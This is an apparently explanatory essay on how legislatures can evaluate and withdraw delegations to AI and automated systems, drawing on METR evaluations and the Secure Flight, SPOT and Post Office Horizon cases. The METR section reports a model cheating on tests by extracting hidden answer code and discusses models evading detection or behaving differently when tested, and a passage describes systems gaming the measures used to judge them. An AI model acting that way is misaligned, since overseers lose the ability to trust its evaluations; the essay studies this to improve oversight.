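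But a track record applies only to the version of the system that produced it, and an update may change how the software behaves. The record can also mislead if it comes mostly from tests that the system can learn to game. Partly for this reason, Rost argues that Goldman's criteria "lose their referent" for the most capable AI, because there are no rival experts at the same level, no consensus among them and no reliable record. Rost's argument could come to hold for tasks that no person can do, but it doesn't hold for disability claims, where the evaluator can consult doctors, caseworkers and appeal tribunals.

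*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing between experts: assessing the issue yourself and assessing how reliable the experts are. It calls the first "extremely unpromising" because experts have the advantage of training, and accepts that Goldman had very good reasons to prefer the second. That is fair for a novice working alone, but an evaluator of the benefits software can combine the two by having doctors and caseworkers decide a sample of claims again and using the results to judge how reliable the system is on the rest.

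### Outcomes that people can check and outcomes they dispute

Track records are useful only where people can eventually agree on what counts as success. Suppose a department uses AI to look for fraud in 100,000 claims. The software flags 1,000, and investigators confirm fraud in 600. The evaluator then asks investigators to examine a random sample of 2,000 claims that the software did not flag, and they find 10 frauds. At that rate, the 99,000 unflagged claims would include about 495 frauds, so the software found roughly 55 percent of the fraud (600 ÷ 1,095). Because the sample contained only 10 frauds, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 910. A larger sample would narrow that range.

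The evaluator needs only records and competent investigators for this, and doesn't have to know how the software chose its suspects. The investigators should not know which claims the software flagged, since that might influence them. Successful appeals against refusals provide similar but incomplete evidence.

The software led the department to investigate 400 people who had done nothing wrong. Even here, elected members have to judge whether finding 600 frauds justified those investigations, because nobody can determine that from records.

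Suppose a region asks an AI system to propose a fair budget for home care. The region has £40 million to divide between two districts, North and South, with 100,000 residents each. In North, 10,000 people need care, and in South, 30,000 do.

| Rule | North | South | Per person needing care in North | Per person needing care in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount per resident | £20m | £20m | £2,000 | £667 |
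| Same amount per person needing care | £10m | £30m | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| The system's proposal | £14m | £26m | £1,400 | £867 |

An evaluator can check that the figures add up, that the counts are accurate and that the budget meets any legal minimum. The evaluator can also report that the proposal lies 40 percent of the way from the second rule to the first. But waiting a year will not show whether 40 percent was the right compromise, because the disagreement is about what the districts owe each other. A more capable system would have no better claim to settle it. Members could choose the percentage before the system runs, and an evaluator could then check whether the system used it.

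Long-term plans combine both difficulties. If an AI system drew up a 30-year plan for flood defences, people might know in 2056 whether it had worked, which would be far too late for a vote on renewal. The legislature could require forecasts of, for example, building costs and river levels for each of the next three years, and check them. Accurate forecasts would be encouraging but would not prove the plan was good. Members would still have to decide how much to spend now to protect future residents.

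Rost raises the harder problem that a very capable system might learn to influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people care about. For example, it could increase the recorded hours of home care by splitting visits into pieces too short to be useful. The people receiving the visits would notice, though, and an evaluator could ask them. The problem is worse where the people affected can't easily tell what has gone wrong, as with a subtle distortion of economic statistics.

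### What current tests can measure

METR measures how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, sees which tasks the model completes, and then finds the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would probably succeed half the time. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

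Long tasks are scarce, making up only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) expanded in January, if long means eight hours or more. As models complete more of the set, small choices in the analysis also affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the uncertainty can be. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gave three results, depending on how it treated the cheating:

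| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR therefore had to rely partly on the provider for its most important conclusion.

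METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported the incidents. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

These limits matter most for a legislature that wants to let an AI system work unsupervised for days, and less for the benefits vote. A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a system handles medical letters, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. The benefits committee would learn more from testing the system on a few hundred real claims.

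### Keeping up with new versions

An accurate evaluation can still arrive after the system has changed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI models in April, August and November 2025 and in June 2026. OTA's studies usually took 18 months to two years, so one that began in April 2025 would have ended between October 2026 and April 2027, at least three evaluations later. METR does not test every model, so the list understates the pace of releases.

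Continuous monitoring is one answer. Suppose experienced caseworkers reassess 200 randomly chosen refusals every month. At four files a day each, this would take two or three people. If an update raised the share of wrong refusals from 10 to 15 percent, a simple statistical alarm would detect the change about 62 percent of the time with one month of data and about 87 percent of the time with two. It would also give a false alarm in roughly one month in 40. This monitoring would catch a fault much sooner than a study every three years, but some people would still lose their benefits before it did.

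An evaluator can find problems before release by keeping a secret set of claims and running each new version on it. Experts do not need to know all the right answers, because the evaluator can compare the new version's decisions with the old version's and send the differences to a panel. If 30 out of 1,000 decisions change, the panel reads 30 files. The evaluator needs to replace the claims regularly, because they may leak to the company and because the eligibility rules change. The comparison will also miss faults that both versions share.

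The legislature could make approval lapse when the software changes. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which an agency would need a new procedure if an update effectively amended the rule the system applies. American regulators of medical devices already use a related approach. A manufacturer can agree with the regulator in advance on the changes it may make to an AI device without a new review, and any other change needs the regulator's review. Rost considers this the most transferable of the arrangements he examined, but warns that a system could defeat it by gaming the agreed limits.

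If every small update ended the approval, the company might put off security fixes. If the company decided which updates were material, it would probably classify very few that way. It would be harder to evade a rule based on behaviour, such as one requiring a fresh review whenever more than 2 percent of decisions on the test set change. The contract should also require the company to keep the previous version available so that the department can use it during the review.

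### Help from AI and from opponents

Evaluators could use AI to narrow the gap in ability. Caputo suggests that it could help Congress and the courts query large records at low cost and find the assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on. This would work best where a person can check what the tool finds. For example, it might find that a refusal letter says there was no specialist's report, although the file contains one on page 83. Someone can confirm that in a minute without trusting the tool.

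Letting the tool give the verdict is riskier, because people who cannot tell whether the benefits software is right may not be able to tell whether the tool's verdict on it is right. Rost notes research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models, which is encouraging but does not establish how much they miss. Depending on the provider's own AI tools would increase the risk.

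Another remedy is to give experts a reason to find each other's mistakes. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as a science court, in which scientists would argue opposing sides of a technical dispute before other scientists, who would rule only on the facts. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a revised version in which experts argue before a jury of ordinary citizens, who consider a policy question and can weigh values as well as facts.

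At a hearing on the benefits software, two teams with equal access to the records would argue, one for renewal and one for revocation. The opposing team might point out that the company's error rate leaves out people who never appealed. The company's team might reply that caseworkers made more mistakes. Without knowing how a language model works, jurors could follow that exchange and notice if either side failed to answer. They could also say how many wrongful refusals they would accept in return for faster decisions, but the legislature would keep the final vote.

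A company can afford better advocates for such a hearing than a claimants' group can, and Goldman's warning about polished speakers applies to jurors too. Public funding for the poorer side would help. Two equal teams can also make a nearly settled question look open. To address this, the court could have both teams agree on a test before the hearing. For example, if they disagreed about claims from people with mental illness, a panel could decide 400 recent claims again, and each team would have to state beforehand what result would change its mind.

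## Whether evidence leads legislatures to withdraw a delegation

Suppose the panel decides the 400 claims again and finds that the benefits software wrongly refuses a quarter of claimants with mental illness, and even the team defending the software accepts the result. The legislature could still renew the permission the following week. Members don't have to act on an evaluation, and sceptics think they usually won't.

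### The sceptics' case

The sceptics argue that legislatures have little demand for evidence, so supplying more of it will change little. In 1995 Congress closed OTA and cut House committee staff by about a third, and it could have reopened OTA in any spending bill since. Members make similar choices with their own office budgets. Jesse Crosson, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Casey Burgat argued in 2021 that as the parties competed more closely for control of Congress, members' offices shifted resources from policy work to communications.

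Members who do read the evidence may already have made up their minds. David Whiteman's 1985 study of how congressional committees used OTA's work distinguished three kinds of use. In substantive use, analysis helps someone form a position. In elaborative use, it helps them refine one, and in strategic use, it helps them defend one they already hold. A long-standing critic of the benefits software who quotes a bad test result is using it strategically, and would probably have found fault with the test if the software had passed.

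A member's own incentives can also stop good evidence from changing their vote. Suppose a member who votes to end a sound system loses 10 points of support, because claimants blame the member for the delays that follow. A member who votes to keep a failing system loses only 2, since few voters will connect a stranger's wrongful refusal with that vote. If *p* is the probability that the system is failing, revocation is the safer vote only when 2*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.83. The good test described earlier raised *p* to 0.585, which was enough to justify revocation for the public but would not make it the safer vote for this member.

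If the sceptics are right, a legislature that built an excellent evaluation office would get better reports but mostly ignore them. Two American programmes for screening airline passengers and the British Post Office's accounting software offer a partial test of this view.

### Passenger screening and the ten conditions

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required that a computer system evaluate every airline passenger. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began building one called CAPPS II. It would collect each passenger's name, address, telephone number and date of birth, and commercial data companies would score how likely the identity was to be genuine. The system would then search government databases and label the passenger an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. Passengers labeled unknown would face extra checks. Those labeled unacceptable would get no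 boarding pass, and TSA would notify the police.

A spending act for 2004, reproduced in ACLU's *Legislation mandating GAO report on CAPPS II* (2004), barred TSA from deploying CAPPS II, except for tests, until GAO had reported on eight issues. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) found that TSA had fully addressed one of them, by setting up an oversight board. TSA estimated that it needed 1.5 million passenger records to test the system properly, but airlines would not supply them because of privacy concerns. One airline agreed and then withdrew after bad publicity. TSA had therefore tested the accuracy of its search tools on 32 simulated records, made from the itineraries of employees and contractors who volunteered.

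The department cancelled CAPPS II in August 2004, six months after GAO's review. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) attributes the cancellation to "a variety of delays and challenges". The review may have contributed, but TSA still had no passenger data, and the commission investigating the 2001 attacks had just recommended that the government check passengers against its own full watch list, which called for a simpler system.

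TSA named that simpler system Secure Flight. In October 2004 U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 334* barred its deployment until GAO reported that ten conditions held:

1. Passengers whom TSA delays or bars from a flight can appeal and correct wrong information.
2. Errors in the databases will not produce a large number of false alarms.
3. TSA has stress-tested the search tools and shown that the system can accurately predict who may be a threat.
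4. The department has an internal board to monitor development.
5. The system has safeguards against abuse.
6. It has substantial protection against hackers.
7. TSA has policies for overseeing how staff use it.
8. Its technical design raises no specific privacy concerns.
9. TSA has made allowances for states with unusual air travel needs, whose residents the system might otherwise flag regularly.
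10. Proper cost estimates and spending plans exist.

The same section ordered TSA to cooperate fully with GAO and answer its requests promptly. It also banned spending on algorithms that assign a risk to passengers who are not on a watch list. The ban withdrew the most disputed part of CAPPS II, and no test result could have lifted it.

GAO's counts show how slowly TSA met the conditions:

| Review | System | Result |
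|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | CAPPS II | 1 of 8 issues addressed |
| March 2005 | Secure Flight | 1 of 10 addressed, 9 under way |
| Early January 2009 | Secure Flight | 5 of 10 not achieved |
| Late January 2009 | Secure Flight | 6 achieved, 3 conditionally achieved, 1 not achieved |
| April 2009 | Secure Flight | 9 achieved, 1 conditionally achieved |
| April 2010 | Secure Flight | 10 achieved |

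The Associated Press covered the early reviews, reporting in 2005 that Secure Flight had failed to meet nine of the ten conditions. TSA put the programme on hold in March 2006 to reassess it. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), GAO still found in June that TSA had not written complete requirements or carried out essential tests.

The best evidence that GAO's reviews changed something comes from a few months in 2009. The department had certified in September 2008 that it met all ten conditions. *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that GAO's auditors disagreed and told congressional staff in January 2009 that five remained unmet. TSA then did more work, and after seeing a draft of GAO's report, it did further work and sent documents on four of the conditions. Without the review, it is hard to explain why a department that had declared itself finished made fixes within weeks.

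The conditions proved less strict than they look. The 2004 act barred deployment until GAO reported that all ten had been met. By 2009, GAO described a rule under which the Secretary of Homeland Security had to certify the conditions and GAO would keep reviewing until TSA met them all. In late January 2009, with six of the ten conditions achieved, GAO judged that TSA had done enough to begin initial operations.

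GAO also treated a condition as "generally achieved" if TSA had completed the key related activities in line with federal guidelines. The statute's requirements were stricter in places, such as proof that the system could predict who was a threat. Papers, Please!'s *GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight* accuses GAO of redefining the conditions. The site campaigns against identity checks, but GAO's wording does differ from the statute's. GAO itself noted in 2009 that TSA had no plan for periodically checking how well the system matched names.

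Even so, the case is hard for the sceptics to explain, because Congress held up a programme it wanted. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress also passed a law requiring TSA to take over passenger screening from the airlines. TSA had planned to start with two airlines in August 2005, so the wait lasted more than three years. In the meantime, airlines kept checking names against lists that left out some suspects.

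But Congress never had to take Secure Flight away from anyone, because the airlines kept running their existing checks and nobody's flight depended on the new system.

### Behaviour detection at airports

TSA's other programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), was already running when GAO questioned it. Officers watched people in airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, and sent some of them for extra screening. The officers made these decisions using a checklist rather than software, but an evaluator still had to ask whether the judgements were any good, as with the benefits software.

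TSA deployed SPOT to 42 airports in the 2007 budget year. GAO found in 2010 that TSA had deployed it without first validating the science. By 2012 the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and cost about $200 million a year.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. In the department's own study, published in 2011, SPOT picked out more high-risk passengers than random selection did, but GAO found serious faults in the study. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so their expectations could have affected the results. Airports also joined the study at different times of year, when the mix of passengers differed. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the behavioural signs were subjective.

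GAO recommended that TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence. The department refused, so GAO took the advice to Congress.

The House had already voted on the question in June 2013, five months before the report came out. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, proposed an amendment to stop any money in the bill from going to behaviour detection (*Homeland Security Amendments Part V*). The House rejected it by 280 votes to 146, with 84 Democrats voting no (ProPublica, *House Vote 205*). Members had known for three years by then that TSA had never validated the programme.

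When the new report appeared, Thompson said that it displayed "what I have been saying for years" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *TSA Behavior Detection Program Should be Defunded*, 2013). This is strategic use in Whiteman's sense. Thompson also described the evidence fairly, and a member who is already opposed may be the only one willing to bring a finding to everyone else's attention.

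Congress took mild action in March 2015. U.S. Congress' *114th Congress Public Law 4* withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters until the agency submitted two reports, one of them giving evidence that behavioural signs can identify dangerous passengers. The sum was less than 3 percent of the account it came from, and none of it was for SPOT. TSA could get the money released by filing the reports, even if neither GAO nor anyone else found the evidence convincing.

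TSA filed its evidence in August 2015, about two months late. Over the next two budget years the department asked for fewer officers, and in the 2017 budget year TSA ended the programme and moved about 2,660 staff to ordinary checkpoint work. It kept using behavioural signs but cut the list from 94 to 36, and sent GAO 178 sources to support those that remained. GAO found that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence, and that the other three supported eight of the signs.

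The programme ended roughly four years after GAO's advice and seven years after its first warning. TSA probably spent more than half a billion dollars on it after the 2013 report, at close to $200 million a year. TSA officials called GAO's recommendation one of several factors. Another was presumably the growing number of passengers, since the transferred officers went to work at the checkpoints.

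### What Parliament could learn about Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. It is ordinary software, supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. When its figures showed money missing, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. More than 900 people were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

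*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. Members of Parliament (MPs) began to notice similar complaints from constituents, but ministers treated the complaints as a matter for the Post Office, which the state owned but did not run from day to day. The Post Office said that Horizon was robust.

In 2012 a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot persuaded the Post Office to hire Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. The Post Office paid the firm and controlled most of the records. In its interim report in July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software, but also that the Post Office had disclosed defects affecting 76 branches. The minister, Jo Swinson, emphasised the first finding in the House of Commons the next day.

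Within a week, a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution in several trials knew of bugs and had not told the courts. MPs did not learn of this advice until it emerged during the sub-postmasters' appeals in 2020.

A Commons committee questioned the Post Office in February 2015. Second Sight told members that it could not get the prosecution files it needed. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, said of possible miscarriages of justice that "so far we have no evidence of that". The committee had no means of checking. It could have demanded documents, but only if it knew which ones to ask for. Parliament dissolved for an election the following month, and by then the Post Office had ended Second Sight's contract.

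The evidence came out because 555 sub-postmasters sued. Their experts read Fujitsu's internal error records, and the Post Office had to admit that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which it had long denied. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust".

Up to this point, the case supports the view that legislatures' problem is a lack of evidence, since some MPs had wanted the truth for years and could not get it. Later events better support the sceptics. Parliament had a detailed judgment from December 2019, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a public inquiry was under way. But hundreds of convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama about the sub-postmasters caused a national outcry. The government announced legislation within days, and in May Parliament passed an act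 quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Nobody withdrew the software. Post Office branches were still using a version of Horizon in 2025, because the replacement kept slipping.

### Why the first case went better

| | Passenger screening | Behaviour detection | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal consequence of a bad finding | No deployment | None, though Congress later held back $25 million until TSA filed reports | None |
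| Stage of use | In development | 176 airports | Every branch |
| Available alternative | Airlines' existing checks | Ordinary checkpoint screening | No replacement ready |
| Organised interests | Airlines withheld data and privacy groups objected | The department defended it | The Post Office and Fujitsu defended it, against scattered sub-postmasters |
| Time to correction | 6 months from GAO's review to the end of CAPPS II | About 4 years from GAO's advice | 15 years from the first press reports to the act |

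Findings seem to have had the most effect where the law attached a consequence to them. TSA had to act when GAO said that it had not met the conditions for Secure Flight, but it could disagree and continue using behaviour detection when GAO said that the method lacked evidence. The Dutch agencies that failed their audit in 2022 were also free to continue, and none of them switched off its algorithm in response.

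However, Congress had attached its strongest condition to the system that was easiest to stop. Secure Flight had no users, whereas SPOT employed 3,000 officers, many of them presumably at airports that members of Congress represented. The radiation monitors that never received a certificate were also not yet in general use. In these cases, the effect of the legal condition can't be separated from the effect of timing.

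Sceptics can also reasonably reply that members write such a condition only when they already have doubts, so the condition may result from demand rather than replace it. Congress was worried about privacy in 2003 and might have stopped CAPPS II without GAO's help.

That is probably part of the explanation, but a condition can outlast the worry that produced it. GAO was still checking Secure Flight in 2010, after control of both Congress and the presidency had changed parties. Later spending acts had to renew the requirement, but carrying forward a paragraph from last year's bill takes much less enthusiasm than winning a new vote against a programme, as Thompson found.

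### How a certificate changes the vote

A condition of this kind also changes what members risk. Suppose the benefits permission lapses unless an auditor certifies the software, and the auditor refuses. A member who wants to keep the software must vote publicly to override the auditor. If the software later proves to be failing, the member might lose 15 points of support instead of 2. A member who lets a sound system lapse might lose only 4 points instead of 10, because the member can point to the auditor's refusal. If *p* is the probability that the software is failing, letting the permission lapse is safer for the member when 15*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.21. The test result that put *p* at 0.585 was too low to change the member's vote before, but it is now more than enough.

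This works only if someone other than the party being judged issues the certificate. English law once had a weak version of such a rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it served no useful purpose. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

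The timing was terrible for sub-postmasters, who could not see Fujitsu's error records and so had little chance of producing that evidence. But keeping section 69 might not have saved them, because testimony from someone familiar with a computer's ordinary operation could usually satisfy it, and the Post Office or Fujitsu could have supplied a witness to say that Horizon was working properly.

An independent certificate could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, it cannot give that official the job of executing the laws. An administration might argue that letting GAO decide when a programme may start does this. Requiring a department to certify its system and GAO to report on the certificate is probably safer, but the department could still start the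 programme over GAO's objections unless the law forbade it.

The auditor would also come under more pressure. Few people lobby hard over a report that members can ignore, but a company that stood to lose a £10 million contract would dispute a refusal in detail. GAO accepted initial operations with six conditions achieved, which may have been a sensible judgement about risk. It is also the kind of compromise to expect from an auditor who knows that a strict answer will stop a programme most members want.

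### Measuring legislative capacity

Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower's 2016 study covered US presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. They treated Congress as having low capacity before the mid-1940s and high capacity afterwards, when it had more professional staff and better-organised committees. When the other party controlled Congress, presidents issued more orders in the early period, apparently to get around it, but fewer in the later period.

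The change in the direction of the relationship suggests that presidents hold back when Congress can check them. But the comparison depends heavily on a single dividing date. The Second World War ended at about the same time, the federal government had grown enormously, and a 1946 law changed how agencies make rules. Any of these could have altered how presidents used executive orders. A count of executive orders would also miss a president's switch to memoranda or other instruments.

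The American states offer more legislatures to compare. In a 2015 study, Frederick Boehmke and Charles Shipan used nursing home inspections to test whether professional legislatures, those with longer sessions, better pay and more staff, have more influence over agencies. They found signs that inspectors' behaviour followed the legislature's political preferences more closely where the legislature was more professional. This suggests that capacity makes a difference, but it doesn't show that members used evidence well, since a capable legislature could also push inspectors effectively towards a bad policy. Professional legislatures are also more common in large states, so other differences between large and small states may explain the result.

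A 2025 study by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang examined the scientific research cited in congressional committee documents from 1995 to 2021. Documents from committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from committees under Republican control, although both had access to the same support agencies. Sceptics can reasonably claim this as support. But a committee can cite a study without being persuaded by it, and it might act on a GAO report without citing any research.

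None of these studies measures whether a legislature ended a failing programme. Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, but the ones with the clearest results involve city governments. In a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues offered a randomly selected group of mayors a briefing on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. The briefing made a municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. So at least some politicians respond to evidence when somebody brings it to them.

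Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 73 trials that American cities ran on their own letters and messages. The cities later adopted only 27 percent of the versions tested, and the strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones. Cities were much more likely to adopt an improvement to a message they already sent than to start sending a new one. If habit matters that much for a letter, it probably matters more for software that an entire department relies on, and would make the department more likely to keep that software.

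### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

A legislature that cares about oversight will probably hire more evaluation staff and also end more failing programmes, even if the staff contribute nothing. Auditors tend to examine programmes that already look troubled. Some of those would have ended anyway, so counting the programmes that end after an audit would overstate the auditors' effect.

Counting revocations can also understate an evaluator's effect. In Jeffrey Banks's model of audits, the possibility of an audit restrains an agency even when none takes place. A benefits department that expected a serious test might decline to buy weak software. The evaluator would then have prevented a failure without leaving a revocation for researchers to count.

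Official records of success don't resolve this. GAO lists both its recommendation on behaviour detection and its advice to Congress as "Closed – Implemented". It counted the advice as implemented because the 2015 act withheld money until TSA filed a report, and the recommendation because TSA had cut the spending, even though the department had rejected the recommendation and never produced the evidence GAO wanted. GAO explains this on the same page, but anyone who added up implemented recommendations would count two clear successes.

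### A comparison that could settle it

The dispute is partly about what would happen if members received the same finding under different rules. A legislature, or several together, could test this by randomly dividing similar AI systems into three groups. Independent evaluators would test every system. They would withhold the first group's results for a year and send the second group's results to members, who could respond as they chose. In the third group, permission would lapse unless the auditor certified the system or members voted to override.

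If members fail to act because they lack evidence, they should end many more failing systems in the second group than in the first, and the certificate should add little. If they won't act on evidence without added pressure, the second group should look like the first and only the third should differ. The most sceptical view is that members would override the auditor or repeal the rule, so all three groups would look alike.

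The study would have to be large. Suppose members end 20 percent of failing systems under one rule and 50 percent under another. Researchers would need about 39 failing systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 15 percent of systems are failing, the study would need about 780 systems across the three groups. American federal agencies report more AI uses than that, but most are too minor to be worth testing.

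Withholding results in the first group would also be hard to defend if the evaluators knew that people were wrongly losing their benefits. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a certificate only for contracts above a set value, such as £5 million. Members would still receive every test result, and researchers could compare systems just above the threshold with those just below it, which should be similar in most other respects. Researchers would have to watch for departments that priced contracts just under £5 million to avoid the rule. They could also compare states that adopted certificates in different years, but this evidence would be weaker because the states most worried about AI would probably adopt them first.

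Any of these designs would also have to record what happened to the systems that passed. A certification requirement could leave claimants worse off than no requirement if it ended every failing system but delayed sound ones for three years, as the wait for Secure Flight might have done.
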